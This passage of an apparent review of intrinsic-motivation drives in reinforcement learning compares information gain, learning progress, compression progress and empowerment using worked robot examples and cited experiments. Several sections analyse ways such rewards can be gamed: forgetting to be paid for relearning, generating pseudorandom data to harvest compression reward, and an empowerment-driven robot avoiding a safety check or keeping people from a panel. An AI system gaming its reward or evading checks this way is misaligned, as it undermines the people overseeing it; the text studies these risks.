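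A designer who adds information gain to a task reward has to choose its weight β, as with other bonuses. *MAXINFORL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) adjusts this weight automatically. The agent keeps a second copy of its policy that changes more slowly. The weight rises when the current policy would gather less information than the slower copy, and falls when it would gather more. The agent uses an ensemble to estimate the uncertainty for the OPAX formula, but not to choose actions.

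In simulated control tasks, MaxInfoRL matched or beat every alternative. The most informative test penalized large movements, which often leads ordinary agents to settle for staying still. One competing method for tuning the weight quickly reduced it to zero and got stuck, while MaxInfoRL kept exploring and achieved the best results. It also beat the standard algorithm on most tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, though it was slightly slower in learning to stand. The main drawback is the extra computation needed to train the ensemble.

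Other researchers are working on estimates that need less computation or are more exact. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) applies Bayesian updating only to the last layer of a neural network, where information gain has an exact formula. The gain was high in unvisited states and fell as the model learned. The agent's preferences for particular outcomes then became the main influence on its actions.

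### How quickly the bonus fades

Caron and colleagues supplied much of the missing theory. They proved that if the agent's beliefs converge on the truth, the information gain converges to zero, and the agent's estimates of long-term reward converge to those for the task alone. In that case, an information-gain bonus does not permanently distort the task.

The guaranteed rate at which the bonus falls can be very slow. For a Gaussian process with d inputs, it is n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations and α describes how smooth the true dynamics are. With α = 2 and two inputs, this is n^(−1/3), so guaranteeing a tenfold fall in the bonus takes 1,000 times as much data. With ten inputs, it takes ten million times as much. The bonus may fall faster for an agent that chooses its own data, but for a robot with dozens of joint and sensor readings it could stay high for a long time.

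They also tested the idea on a simulated car in a valley, with more noise at high speeds and near the bottom. An agent that planned for expected information gain got out of the valley within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs. When the bonus was total predictive uncertainty, which includes the noise, the same planner succeeded in 8. Planning also mattered. When the noise was uniform, an agent that received the information-gain bonus only after acting scored no better than one that acted at random.

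In a simple chain of 50 states, Gaussian processes did only slightly better than ensembles. Caron and colleagues take this as a sign that ensembles are reliable enough to guide exploration, though a real environment such as a kitchen is much more complex.

### Why estimates still mistake noise for ignorance

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) found in *From Curiosity to Competence* that information gain often fails to solve the noisy-television problem in practice, although the results above suggest that it does. One of their agents learned a world model from images and received a reward for information gain. In a harmless maze whose walls moved at random, it fixated on the walls and rarely reached the goal.

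I think part of the explanation is that the reward measured information gained about the current state of the world, rather than about how the world works. It compared the state that the model inferred after seeing an image with the state it had predicted beforehand. Belikov illustrates the difference between the two kinds of gain with a fair die. The agent learns which face came up on each throw, so a reward for learning about the current state is log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, every time. A reward for learning how the die behaves is almost zero once the agent knows that the die is fair. The literature uses "information gain" for both quantities, but only the second fades in a random world.

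The choice of which unknown to learn about cannot be the whole explanation. A simpler agent in the same study estimated how the world works by counting transitions, and it was still drawn to unpredictable patches of ice. Random outcomes take many more observations to learn than reliable ones, and until the agent has enough data, its estimate of what it does not know partly reflects the noise.

This effect can be large in an ensemble. Suppose each network estimates the latch's success rate from its own random resample of the same 100 attempts. If the latch opened 50 times, the variance between the estimates is about 0.0025. If it opened 99 times, the variance is about 0.0001. A bonus equal to the variance, like Plan2Explore's, would be 25 times higher for the unreliable latch. The exact expected information gains are nearly the same, at 0.0070 and 0.0065 bits.

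Dividing by the noise variance, as the OPAX formula does, corrects this bias only if the agent knows how noisy each situation is. The CIG method estimates a single noise level from the model's errors on its training data, and one level cannot be right for both latches. Early in training, those errors also include mistakes that more data would correct, so the method can overestimate the noise.

Ensembles can also understate what an agent does not know. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) examines ensembles that predict long-term value instead of the next observation. The networks learned from shared targets, so they converged on the same answer, and the variance between them fell to about 10⁻⁷. Such agreement comes from the training method, so it is not evidence that the agent has learned anything.

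### What calibration would require

A model is calibrated if its margins of error contain the true value as often as they are supposed to. The guarantee for OPAX requires a stricter form of calibration, in which, with high probability, the true average outcome lies within a stated multiple of the model's standard deviation for every state and action after every episode. Gaussian processes meet this condition if the real dynamics are as smooth as the designer assumed. For neural networks, Sukhija and colleagues point to methods that correct the margins afterwards, which often work well but lack the same guarantee.

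Checking forecasts against outcomes is not enough to establish this kind of calibration. A robot may give the same 50% chance of opening to a new latch and to one that has opened in 50 of 100 attempts. Both forecasts may be calibrated, yet the expected information gain from the next attempt is 40 times higher for the new latch. An engineer would have to repeat the same action in the same state many times, then compare the average result with the model's margin of error for that average, to tell whether the model has separated noise from ignorance.

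That takes time on a real robot and is possible only in states the robot can visit repeatedly. The margins matter most in places the robot has never been, where there are no data to test them. Safe exploration methods such as ActSafe use the same kind of margin to decide where a robot may go, so a model that is overconfident about an unfamiliar place could also lead the robot to treat a dangerous action as safe.

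## Learning progress

Learning progress rewards an agent for a fall in its errors instead of for the errors themselves. The agent can compute it from a record of its past mistakes, without the calibrated beliefs that information gain requires. The working formula is

LP = mean error in an older window − mean error in a recent window,

where a window is a run of attempts at the same activity. Suppose a robot can choose between three activities, and its error is the share of outcomes it predicts wrongly.

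| Activity | Older error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Rewarding the robot for learning progress leads it to the learnable activity, rather than the random one it would choose if rewarded for prediction error. The reward stops once the error on the learnable activity settles at, say, 0.05. If each window begins where the last one ended, the rewards add up to 0.35, the total drop in error from 0.40 to 0.05, however long the robot takes.

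### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, calls his original reward for prediction error optimistic because it assumed that a model with large errors would improve. His revised 1991 design rewarded lasting changes in the model. Noise produced large errors but changed the model little in the long run, so it earned little reward.

The later theory measures improvement in bits. The agent stores everything it has observed and done, and keeps looking for a shorter description of it. When its compression program changes from p_old to p_new, the reward is

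r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h),

where C is the number of bits needed to encode the history h. Suppose a lamp has alternated between red and green 100 times. A robot that has not noticed the pattern needs 1 bit per flash, or 100 bits. Once it notices, it may need only 10 bits for the rule and the first colour, so it earns 90. A record of 100 coin tosses takes about 100 bits however long the robot studies it, and 100 views of a dark room take almost none from the start, so neither pays.

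Ideally, the agent would choose activities in which it will make progress next. Schmidhuber and Herrmann, in *Position*, define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from further engagement. Most working systems estimate future progress from recent progress, assuming that an agent that has been improving at an activity will continue to improve.

Schmidhuber proposes compression progress both as an explanation of science, art and jokes and as a design for machines. He explicitly sets aside the possibility of curiosity being harmful. In his framework, a penalty for bumping into a wall is part of the extrinsic reward, so someone has to supply it separately from the curiosity reward.

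### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

A robot with several things to do can get a false signal of progress. If it moves from the random activity in the table to the mastered one, its error drops from 0.50 to 0.05 although it has learned nothing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, solved this by comparing errors only within the same kind of activity. Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, also has to work out what the kinds are, since a robot does not start out knowing that gripping an object differs from making a sound. It has four steps:

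1. The robot stores each experience as a list of numbers: its sensor readings, the settings of its action and the readings that followed.
2. All experiences start in one region. When a region holds about 250 of them, the algorithm splits it in two at some value of one sensor or action setting, chosen to make the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of errors. The algorithm averages roughly the last 25 errors and subtracts the result from the same average 15 attempts earlier.
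4. The robot lists some possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the action whose region shows the most progress. A fixed share of its actions are random, so it keeps sampling the other regions.

In the first test, a simulated two-wheeled robot made sounds that affected a toy, and had to predict its distance from the toy. Sounds in one range of pitch made the toy move at random, sounds in a second range stopped it, and sounds in a third made it jump to the robot. After 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on the sounds that brought the toy to it, because the distance was then always close to zero. It later moved on to the sounds that stopped the toy, where the distance depended on how the robot drove. It rarely made the sounds that caused the toy to move at random.

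Over 100 runs, the robot learned the harder part about 2.6 times faster than one that acted at random, even though it spent time on the easy part first. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that a robot rewarded for prediction errors might keep running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. Rewarding learning progress should end that habit once the predictions stop improving, but it would not prevent the first collisions.

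The second test used a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat. The robot could turn its head, crouch and bite, or bash with a leg. Its sensors told it only whether it saw a toy, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, its behaviour changed in this order:

1. It acted at random and hardly ever managed to bite or bash anything.
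2. It only looked around.
3. It bit in all directions.
4. It bashed in all directions.
5. It looked around near one of the toys.
6. It bit the toy that it could bite.
7. It bashed the toy that it could bash, while looking at it.

Nobody had programmed this order or given the robot a reward for biting toys. Because each run on the robot took hours, Oudeyer and colleagues ran 200 more in a simulation built from recordings of the real robot. All 200 runs reached a period of regular successful biting, and 78% reached a period of regular successful bashing. Only 34% showed the full pattern, in which looking came first and badly aimed bites and bashes came before well-aimed ones.

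The experiment posed little risk of harm because the robot could not walk and the toys came to rest before each new action. People walking past could set off the sensor for swinging objects, so the robot registered them only as unexplained changes in that sensor's reading. If it could not learn to predict those changes, the learning-progress drive could lead it to ignore people, as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module might.

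### Progress on self-chosen goals

A robot can learn to predict exactly how it will miss a cup and still be unable to pick it up. Competence progress measures improvement in skill rather than in prediction. For each goal the agent has set itself, progress is its recent success rate minus its earlier one, and the agent practices more on the goals with the most progress.

SAGG-RIAC (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) divides a space of goals into regions, much as Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity divides a space of actions and sensor readings. CURIOUS (Colas and colleagues, 2019) tracks progress on groups of goals that its designers defined. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) reports that related methods have taught physical robots skills such as tool use in a few dozen hours. It also says that dividing the space works only if a few numbers can describe a goal, while fixed groups can hide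 differences within a group and fail to capture how practice in one group helps in another.

These limits matter when the goals are sentences, because an agent then has far more goals than it can test. Testing each of 25,000 goals once every 1,000 practice episodes would take 25 test episodes per practice episode.

MAGELLAN avoids these tests by learning to predict the agent's success. The agent is a small language model with 248 million parameters. A second copy of the model, trained on the results of recent attempts, estimates the probability that the agent will achieve a given goal. Progress is the absolute difference between the current estimate and one from an older version of this copy. The model represents similar goals in similar ways, so success at growing one plant also changes the estimates for others.

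Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text-based world where growing a lion requires a chain of steps that starts with watering a plant. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible with the objects available, and only about 25 involved carnivores. Over 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined goal groups to reach 90% success in every category. On goals the agent had not practised, MAGELLAN's estimates of the success rate were off by 0.11 on average. The average error was 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and 0.09 for one that used expert-defined groups.

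The method with expert groups still learned faster. Its designers had put all the impossible goals in one group, so it could easily avoid them, while MAGELLAN explored by picking at random from a list of mostly impossible goals. The difficulty with large goal spaces has therefore been observed in practice. MAGELLAN makes progress much easier to measure, but an agent still has to find a first goal on which it can make progress.

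An agent that has practised many goals can also accept one from a person. In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on goals it sampled itself, in a simulated grid where cells form lifelike moving patterns. People could then guide a pattern through a maze by giving the agent directions. Such an agent is easier to direct than one that only seeks novelty, though someone still has to decide which goals it may set itself.

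### Learning Progress Monitoring

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduced Learning Progress Monitoring, which applies learning progress to predictions from images. One neural network predicts the next observation. A second network predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is this predicted error minus the first network's actual current error, both on a logarithmic scale.

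The logarithm makes the reward depend on proportional improvement. Reducing the error from 0.40 to 0.30 gives the same reward as reducing it from 0.04 to 0.03, so the agent can keep getting rewards by refining predictions that are already good.

A simpler design would save the old version of the model and compare it directly with the new one. Hou and colleagues prove that this comparison can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information. If the reward uses the expected old error instead, then under simplifying assumptions about the noise, it is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and it is zero when the gain is zero. That multiple is only a lower bound, so a large reward does not prove that the agent learned a lot.

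In the test with handwritten digits, the rewards for random and predictable transitions both fell to zero after about 150 training steps, much sooner than with the method that subtracts estimated noise. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, the agent reached 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when one of its actions triggered random pictures, the best result in each case. Without either source of noise, it reached about 1,269, slightly fewer than the 1,276 reached with a method that rewards distance from remembered states.

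In the simulation of a car in a valley, Learning Progress Monitoring did worse without noise by a larger margin, covering 76.5% of the range of positions and speeds while four other methods covered between 82% and 91%. It did better than all of them only when there was noise. The method therefore seems worth using where noise is likely, as it would be on most robots.

Hou and colleagues also tested the learning-progress method in a grid world where stepping into lava is fatal. It reached the goal about as often as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which rewards prediction error, and more often than the other methods. Rewarding learning progress instead of prediction error gave no clear advantage in avoiding the lava.

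### Slow and noisy estimates

Learning progress is a small difference between two averages, so chance can easily hide it. Suppose the robot in the first example uses windows of 25 attempts. For the random activity, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is larger than the real progress of 0.10 on the learnable activity. About one time in four, the random activity will appear to improve by more than 0.10.

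Windows of 400 attempts would reduce the standard deviation to 0.035. But the robot would then need 800 attempts at each activity before its first estimate, and it would be slow to detect when it had stopped making progress on an activity.

Some systems, including MAGELLAN, use the absolute value of progress to detect forgetting as well. With a simple windowed estimate, this makes the noise worse because chance rises and falls no longer cancel out. With windows of 25, the random activity would score 0.11 on average from chance alone, while the learnable one would score about 0.14.

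Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, names noisy errors in sensory predictions as the main challenge for this kind of drive. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, let different rewards decide which grid puzzles a model trained on, when 8 of the 32 kinds were pure noise. With a reward for prediction error, 50.4% of the training went to noise. A reward for progress was clearly better, at 21.9%, but this was not far below the 25% that equal treatment would give. The model's final accuracy was also only slightly higher with the progress reward (0.387) than with equal treatment (0.376). It was 0.391 when the model trained only on learnable puzzles.

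### Paying for what was forgotten

Suppose a robot forgets a skill it had mastered, so its error rises from 0.05 to 0.30, and then practices until the error returns to 0.05. If forgetting counts as negative progress, the robot loses 0.25 in reward and then regains it, for a total of zero. If the designer replaces negative progress with zero, which engineers call clipping, the robot receives 0.25 per cycle. If the reward is the absolute value of progress, the robot receives 0.50 per cycle, because it is rewarded for forgetting as well as relearning.

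Mittal and Gupta prove the general point. If E is the error on a fixed test, the signed rewards over T steps add up to

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = E₀ − E_T,

because every intermediate value cancels. The agent cannot earn more than its real improvement on that test. When Mittal and Gupta moved a model back and forth between better and worse states, the clipped reward reached 1.417 although performance had declined by 0.072. This confirms the flaw in the reward, but the experimenters imposed the cycle, so it does not show that an agent would discover the trick.

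MAGELLAN is less likely to reward forgetting than its formula suggests, because it uses absolute learning progress only to choose which goals the agent practises. The agent earns its reward for reaching those goals, so it gains nothing by forgetting. The measure also sends the agent back to skills that are getting worse.

Signed progress also loses its guarantee if the agent measures errors on whatever it is doing at the time, as most robots do. In the puzzle experiments, progress measured this way was about 40 times the progress on a fixed test. A fixed test can also fail if the model memorises it. In one such case, the apparent progress was 2.39 while performance on fresh examples got worse by 1.50. A robot in an unfamiliar building would have no suitable test. Mittal and Gupta describe their result as a condition on measurement, not a guarantee of safety.

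### An incentive to stay ignorant

A drive that rewards signed progress on a fixed activity gives an agent little reason to delay learning. The learnable activity in the first table yields a total reward of 0.35 whether the robot learns it now or later, and most agents discount later rewards. If the discount is 1% per step, waiting 100 steps reduces the value of the same progress to 37%.

An agent could do better by creating something new to learn. Looks's *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* discusses a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk in which an agent uses a short random seed to generate a long sequence of bits that looks random. At first the agent does not look at the seed, so it has to store the whole sequence. It then reads the seed, which is enough to reproduce every bit, and collects a large reward for compression that grows with the length of the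 sequence. The trick would not work for an agent that had unlimited computing power and ignored running time, since it could find the seed by trying every possibility, but compression progress is meant for agents with limited resources.

Gershman proposes a drive that rewards an agent for doing better at its goals than it expected. Gershman considers whether an agent could also cheat by learning slowly so that its errors stay large, and argues that this would not benefit the agent because it would also reach fewer goals.

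Both cases are arguments, and neither includes an experiment in which an agent learned to keep itself ignorant. The robot dog could not have planned to do this, because its algorithm used only the progress expected from the next action, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about agents that plan far ahead. Looks suggests weighting progress by the importance of the data, so that pseudorandom bits bring no reward while books and faces bring some. Someone would have to choose those weights, and the drive would then depend on what its inputs mean.

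## How these drives differ from empowerment

Suppose a robot can try something in one of four places:

- The known panel has two buttons. One lights a red lamp and the other a green one. The robot has pressed each button 50 times and knows which is which.
- The coin screen shows heads or tails at random, whatever the robot presses. The robot has watched 100 tosses and knows that the coin is fair.
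- The new panel has one button for a blue lamp and one for a yellow lamp, but the robot does not know which button lights which.
- The plank crosses a gap and is equally likely to be sound or rotten. If it is sound, the robot reaches a panel on the far side that it already knows how to use. If it is rotten, the robot falls and breaks for good.

The table gives the value of each drive for one try. The empowerment figures look one action ahead.

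| | Known panel | Coin screen | New panel | Plank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus, 1/√N | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected surprise (bits) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning progress so far | 0 | 0 on average | no record | no record |
| Empowerment before the try (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Empowerment after the try (bits) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 if sound, 0 if rotten |

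The robot has to calculate empowerment from its own beliefs, so its empowerment at the new panel is zero at first. It believes either button is equally likely to light either lamp, so its choice of button gives no information about which lamp will light. One press shows it what both buttons do and raises its empowerment to 1 bit, the value an observer who knew the wiring would have calculated from the start.

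At the near end of the plank, the robot has 1 bit of empowerment because it can stay or step, with different results. If it steps, it has 1 bit half the time and 0 bits the other half, an average of 0.5. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore stays off the plank, much as Salge and Polani's agent stands near the cliff without jumping. Expected information gain, by contrast, is the same for the plank as for the new panel.

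### Two uses of the same formula

Information gain and empowerment both measure mutual information with the agent's future observation, S′. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) puts several intrinsic drives in one notation, which shows where the two differ. In simplified form, information gain is I(S′; θ | a), the mutual information between the observation and the unknown workings of the world, θ, given the planned actions, a. Empowerment is the maximum of I(S′; A), the mutual information between the observation and the agent's own choice of action, A.

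Biehl and colleagues also include predictive information, which measures how much the next few observations reveal about the ones after them. If the robot plans to press the same button twice, predictive information is 1 bit at the new panel, because the first lamp shows what the second will be. It is zero at the known panel, where the robot can already predict both lamps.

In the version of empowerment that Biehl and colleagues use, the agent scores a plan by the empowerment it would have at the end. To calculate that empowerment, it averages over everything it might observe along the way. At the new panel, this average includes the result of the first press, so the robot's empowerment is calculated as if it had learned nothing from that press. The panel's empowerment stays at zero however many presses the plan contains. The robot would discover 1 bit of control if it pressed a button, but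 the formula gives it no reason to press one.

Planning with Thompson sampling reverses this result. The agent picks one possible world at random from its beliefs and plans as if it were real. The new panel then has 1 bit of empowerment from the start, because the robot assumes it knows the wiring. Information gain no longer works as a drive, because an agent that assumes it knows θ has nothing to learn about it. Biehl and colleagues note that the method rules out any drive that depends on beliefs about θ.

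### Value that runs out

The new panel gives the robot 1 bit of information in total. The known panel gives it 1 bit of empowerment for every step it stays there, or 100 bits over 100 steps. A robot rewarded for information gain therefore has to keep moving on to new things, while one rewarded for empowerment can stay where it is.

Information gain also depends on the agent's history. Two identical robots in the same spot can receive different rewards because one has been there before, but their empowerment is the same if both know how everything works. Tests of a curious robot in its first week are therefore a poor guide to its behaviour a year later, when most of its original rewards have run out. A map of empowerment stays valid until the building or the robot changes, if the model behind it was accurate.

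Noise makes the drives differ further. Suppose the known panel develops a fault that lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, and the robot has learned this rate. Each press now gives 0.47 bits of surprise on average, empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53, and information gain stays at zero. A robot rewarded for surprise would therefore prefer the faulty panel to a working one, while empowerment would lead it to prefer the working one. A robot rewarded for information gain would have no preference, at least when it can estimate that gain correctly.

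A person who switches the lamps at random one time in ten has the same effect as the fault. A robot rewarded for surprise would benefit from that person's presence. A robot rewarded for information gain would get reward from the person until it had learned their habits, which could take a very long time. A robot rewarded for empowerment would have a reason to avoid the person or keep them away from the panel.

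The result changes if the person responds to the robot. Suppose a person looks up nine times out of ten when the robot beeps, and one time out of ten when it is silent. The robot has 0.53 bits of empowerment over what the person does. A robot that maximises only its own empowerment would choose to be near people it can influence over people who ignore it. That is a poor basis for safety, and a good reason to measure the person's empowerment as well, as Salge and Polani proposed.

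### When curiosity protects the robot

The new panel and the plank each offer 1 bit of information, so a robot that looks only one step ahead has no reason to prefer the panel. If the robot looks further ahead, it can take into account that it will learn nothing more once it is broken.

Suppose the robot can always find another unknown worth 1 bit, and it discounts later rewards by 1% per step. Learning from safe unknowns forever is worth 100 bits. If the robot steps on the plank, it gets 1 bit now and has an even chance of continuing, for a total of 50.5 bits. It therefore stays off. In general, the risk is worth taking only if

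g − r > γ p V,

where g is the information the risky action offers, r is the information available from a safe one, γ is the discount factor, p is the chance of breaking, and V is the value of all later learning. With γ = 0.99, the plank would have to offer at least 49.5 bits more than a safe unknown. With γ = 0.5, half a bit more would be enough.

This protection disappears when the robot runs out of other things to learn. If ten safe unknowns remain and the robot does not discount future learning, stepping on the plank first gives an expected total of 6 bits, and stepping on it last gives 11. The best plan is to learn everything else and then step on the plank, when the robot has no further learning to lose. Empowerment does not run out in this way, so a robot driven by it would still have a reason to stay off the plank.

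The robot's model also has to include the possibility of breaking. If engineers repair and restart the robot after every accident, as the OPAX proof assumes with its reset, the robot loses little or no learning by breaking. Above all, the calculation protects only the robot. Injuring a person or smashing a vase usually does not stop the robot from learning, so it does not lower V.

### Exploring among lava and ice

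Mantiuk and colleagues compared the drives in agents that had to learn how their world worked as they explored it. The world was a grid containing walls, lava that killed the agent, and ice where its movements had random results. The agent started in a corner and first had to get through a narrow gap between walls and lava. It could then reach a larger area either by a shortcut across the ice or by a longer, reliable route.

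The simpler agent, which counted transitions, ran five times with each drive, for 10,000 steps per run. With information gain as its reward, it discovered more of the grid than with any other drive, but it died often because it kept returning to the ice and slipping from there into the lava. With empowerment as its reward, it never died and never left its starting state.

The new panel shows that the agent stayed because moving from a known state to an unknown one lowered its estimated empowerment. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right, so a state with known, distinct results for all three actions had log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment. In a state it had never visited, its model treated every result as equally likely for every action, so its estimated empowerment there was zero.

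When Mantiuk and colleagues added the two rewards together, the agent explored most of the grid and began to avoid the ice once it had learned that it could not control its movements there. It discovered more states per death than with either reward alone.

The agent that learned from images was built on Dreamer and ran for a million steps. Here the empowerment reward was only an approximation, because it assumed random actions instead of finding the best distribution of actions. The empowerment agent explored its whole starting room but never got through the gap. Adding the rewards together helped again, though less than before.

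To separate the effects of danger and randomness, Mantiuk and colleagues then trained Dreamer agents in grids that were either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. Each agent first explored with only an intrinsic reward, then was tested on a task in a new layout. Novelty and information gain led to better results in predictable grids, while empowerment led to better results in random ones.

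In predictable grids, the empowerment agent stayed in what Mantiuk and colleagues call a "comfort zone", either far from walls and lava or close to where it started. In random grids it kept moving, because standing still was not enough to keep its influence. The novelty agent encountered the least variety, because its internal description of the world kept changing slightly as it learned, so familiar places counted as new.

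These results support the idea that empowerment makes an agent cautious, but the caution came at the cost of exploring almost nothing.

### Combining information gain and empowerment

Adding information gain to empowerment removes the penalty for entering unknown places. At the new panel, the robot's first press gives it 1 bit of information, and after that it has 1 bit of empowerment at every step, so it no longer loses anything by leaving the known panel. As the robot learns, information gain fades and empowerment remains, so the balance automatically shifts toward empowerment.

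The sum does not reliably keep the robot off the plank. Stepping on it earns 1 bit for finding out whether it is sound, plus the 1 bit of empowerment that the robot has at the near end. That total of 2 bits is more than the 1 bit at either panel, so a robot that looks only one step ahead would step on the plank. A robot that discounts future rewards by 1% per step would stay at the known panel, because staying there is worth 100 bits and stepping on the plank is worth 51.5.

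Mantiuk and colleagues also tried multiplying the two rewards. In their four kinds of grid, the sum and the product generally did at least as well as either reward alone. But the product can fail, as it does at the new panel, where it is always zero because the robot has no empowerment before the first press and nothing to learn after it. Of the four places, only the plank has a positive product. Most real skills take many attempts to learn, so the robot would have some control while it still had something to learn, and the product would be less extreme.

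In both experiments and examples, a combined reward can improve the balance between discovery and damage, but it sets no limit on the damage.

### Whether knowledge and control need each other

Gopnik (2024), in *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain*, argues that learning and control support each other. Gopnik starts from the view that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Learning an accurate causal model gives an agent more control because it then knows which actions bring about which results. Trying to gain control also helps the agent learn, since it has to vary its actions and watch what follows, which is how to test a causal hypothesis.

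The new panel fits this argument well, since one press gives the robot 1 bit of information and 1 bit of empowerment. The word "gain" in Gopnik's title is important because a robot rewarded for an increase in empowerment would have a reason to try the new panel, if it expected that increase, whereas a robot rewarded for the empowerment it already has would stay at the known panel. *Towards empowerment gain through causal structure learning in model-based reinforcement learning* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same connection by combining a causal world model with an empowerment drive.

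The link between learning and empowerment is weaker when the agent learns about things it cannot affect. A robot could learn that a coin shown on a screen is biased without gaining influence over it. Learning can also lower the robot's estimate of its control, for instance if it finds that a button no longer works.

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how people explore Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players gather food, make tools and fight monsters. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal or a score. The researchers also trained artificial agents for a million steps each. One kind of agent was rewarded for visiting varied states, another for reaching the edge of familiar territory, using Random Network Distillation, and a third directly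 for the game's milestones, such as making a pickaxe.

The adults explored more successfully than both kinds of intrinsically motivated agent on all five of the study's measures. The children did about as well as the agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar territory, except that they covered more of the map. Lidayan and colleagues then calculated each player's information gain, empowerment and, as a third measure, the variety of states visited. Among adults, all three were higher in players who reached more milestones. Among children, this was true of variety and empowerment but not of information gain. One possible reason is that the children tried many actions that had no effect.

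The result for adults is not very secure. The study's preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), had the same number of participants and reported no link between information gain and progress for adults either.

The measures also differ from the rewards in the earlier examples. Lidayan and colleagues estimated information gain from log(1 + N), where N is the number of times the player had tried a particular action in a particular state. Pressing a button with no effect 100 times would add 4.6 nats to the total, so this measure is closer to novelty than to information gain.

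Their empowerment score adds up the control a player has experienced in every state so far. Unexplored states contribute almost nothing, so the score tends to rise as the player discovers new things to control. The score is closer to Gopnik's empowerment gain than to the reward that kept the agent in its corner of the lava grid. Some of the correlation between empowerment and exploration is therefore built into the measure.

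Variety rose quickly at the start of play, then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily throughout. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that agents might do best with a reward for variety early on and one for empowerment later. They did not train an agent on empowerment because the computation would have been too demanding, so they could not test whether such a reward would make an agent explore as people do.

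### When learning costs control

Knowledge and control can also conflict. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring once, at a time the agent cannot predict, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses between two modes. Inspection tells it whether the alarm will ever ring, but then switches off a display. Play keeps the display on, and the agent's buttons affect which random digits and colours appear. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it has nothing to learn from watching the display. It can hear the alarm in either mode.

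Viteri and colleagues judge exploration by whether the agent's records could replace the experience it would have had by acting differently. The records pass this test if the agent inspected, because a computer could generate suitable display readings from the known rule and copy the alarm readings. They fail if the agent chose play, because the alarm might still ring after any period of silence. In the worst case, someone using those records to answer the inspection question could do no better than toss a coin.

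They then calculated which choice would earn the most reward under each drive. With a reward for surprise, the best policy always skips inspection, as it does with a pseudo-count bonus over any period of at least 64 steps. The same is true of empowerment, because the display gives the agent 1 bit of control at every second step, and inspection would permanently end that control. A robot rewarded for its own empowerment could have the same reason to avoid a safety check that permanently reduced what it could do.

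An agent rewarded for information gain does best by inspecting, as long as it discounts later rewards or counts them only up to a fixed time. Otherwise, the two choices are equally good. Under the beliefs that Viteri and colleagues assumed, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the alarm and eventually resolves all of it in either mode. In play mode, it does so by hearing the alarm or by becoming ever more certain that the alarm will not ring.

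How a reward measures a change in belief also affects what the agent chooses. Suppose an agent can either learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each possible world, the first option earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, so the agent would choose to learn less.

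These results concern the best possible policy under each reward, in worlds designed to bring out the differences, so they do not show how often trained agents would make such mistakes. One of them favors information gain. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, a policy that gathers strictly more evidence always has higher expected total information gain, without discounting. The theorem does not consider the downsides of gathering that evidence, so if the plank were the only thing left to learn about, stepping on it would count as better exploration than leaving it alone.

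## What an unconstrained exploration drive can lead to

A robot that falls off a plank may be unable to get back up and try again. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning rules out such cases by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and proved that an agent that explores enough to guarantee good results in every environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

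### A theorem about traps

The theorem concerns agents that explore to find reward. At each step the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its expected future reward, discounted and scaled to the same range. An agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its value converges with probability 1 to the best value available from its current situation. An agent stuck in a trap meets this condition, because nothing else it could do there would be better.

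The theorem also needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent does something, such as stepping on a plank, only n times, although it keeps getting the chance to do it again.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one, except that the next try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent never makes that try, so its experience is the same in both worlds.
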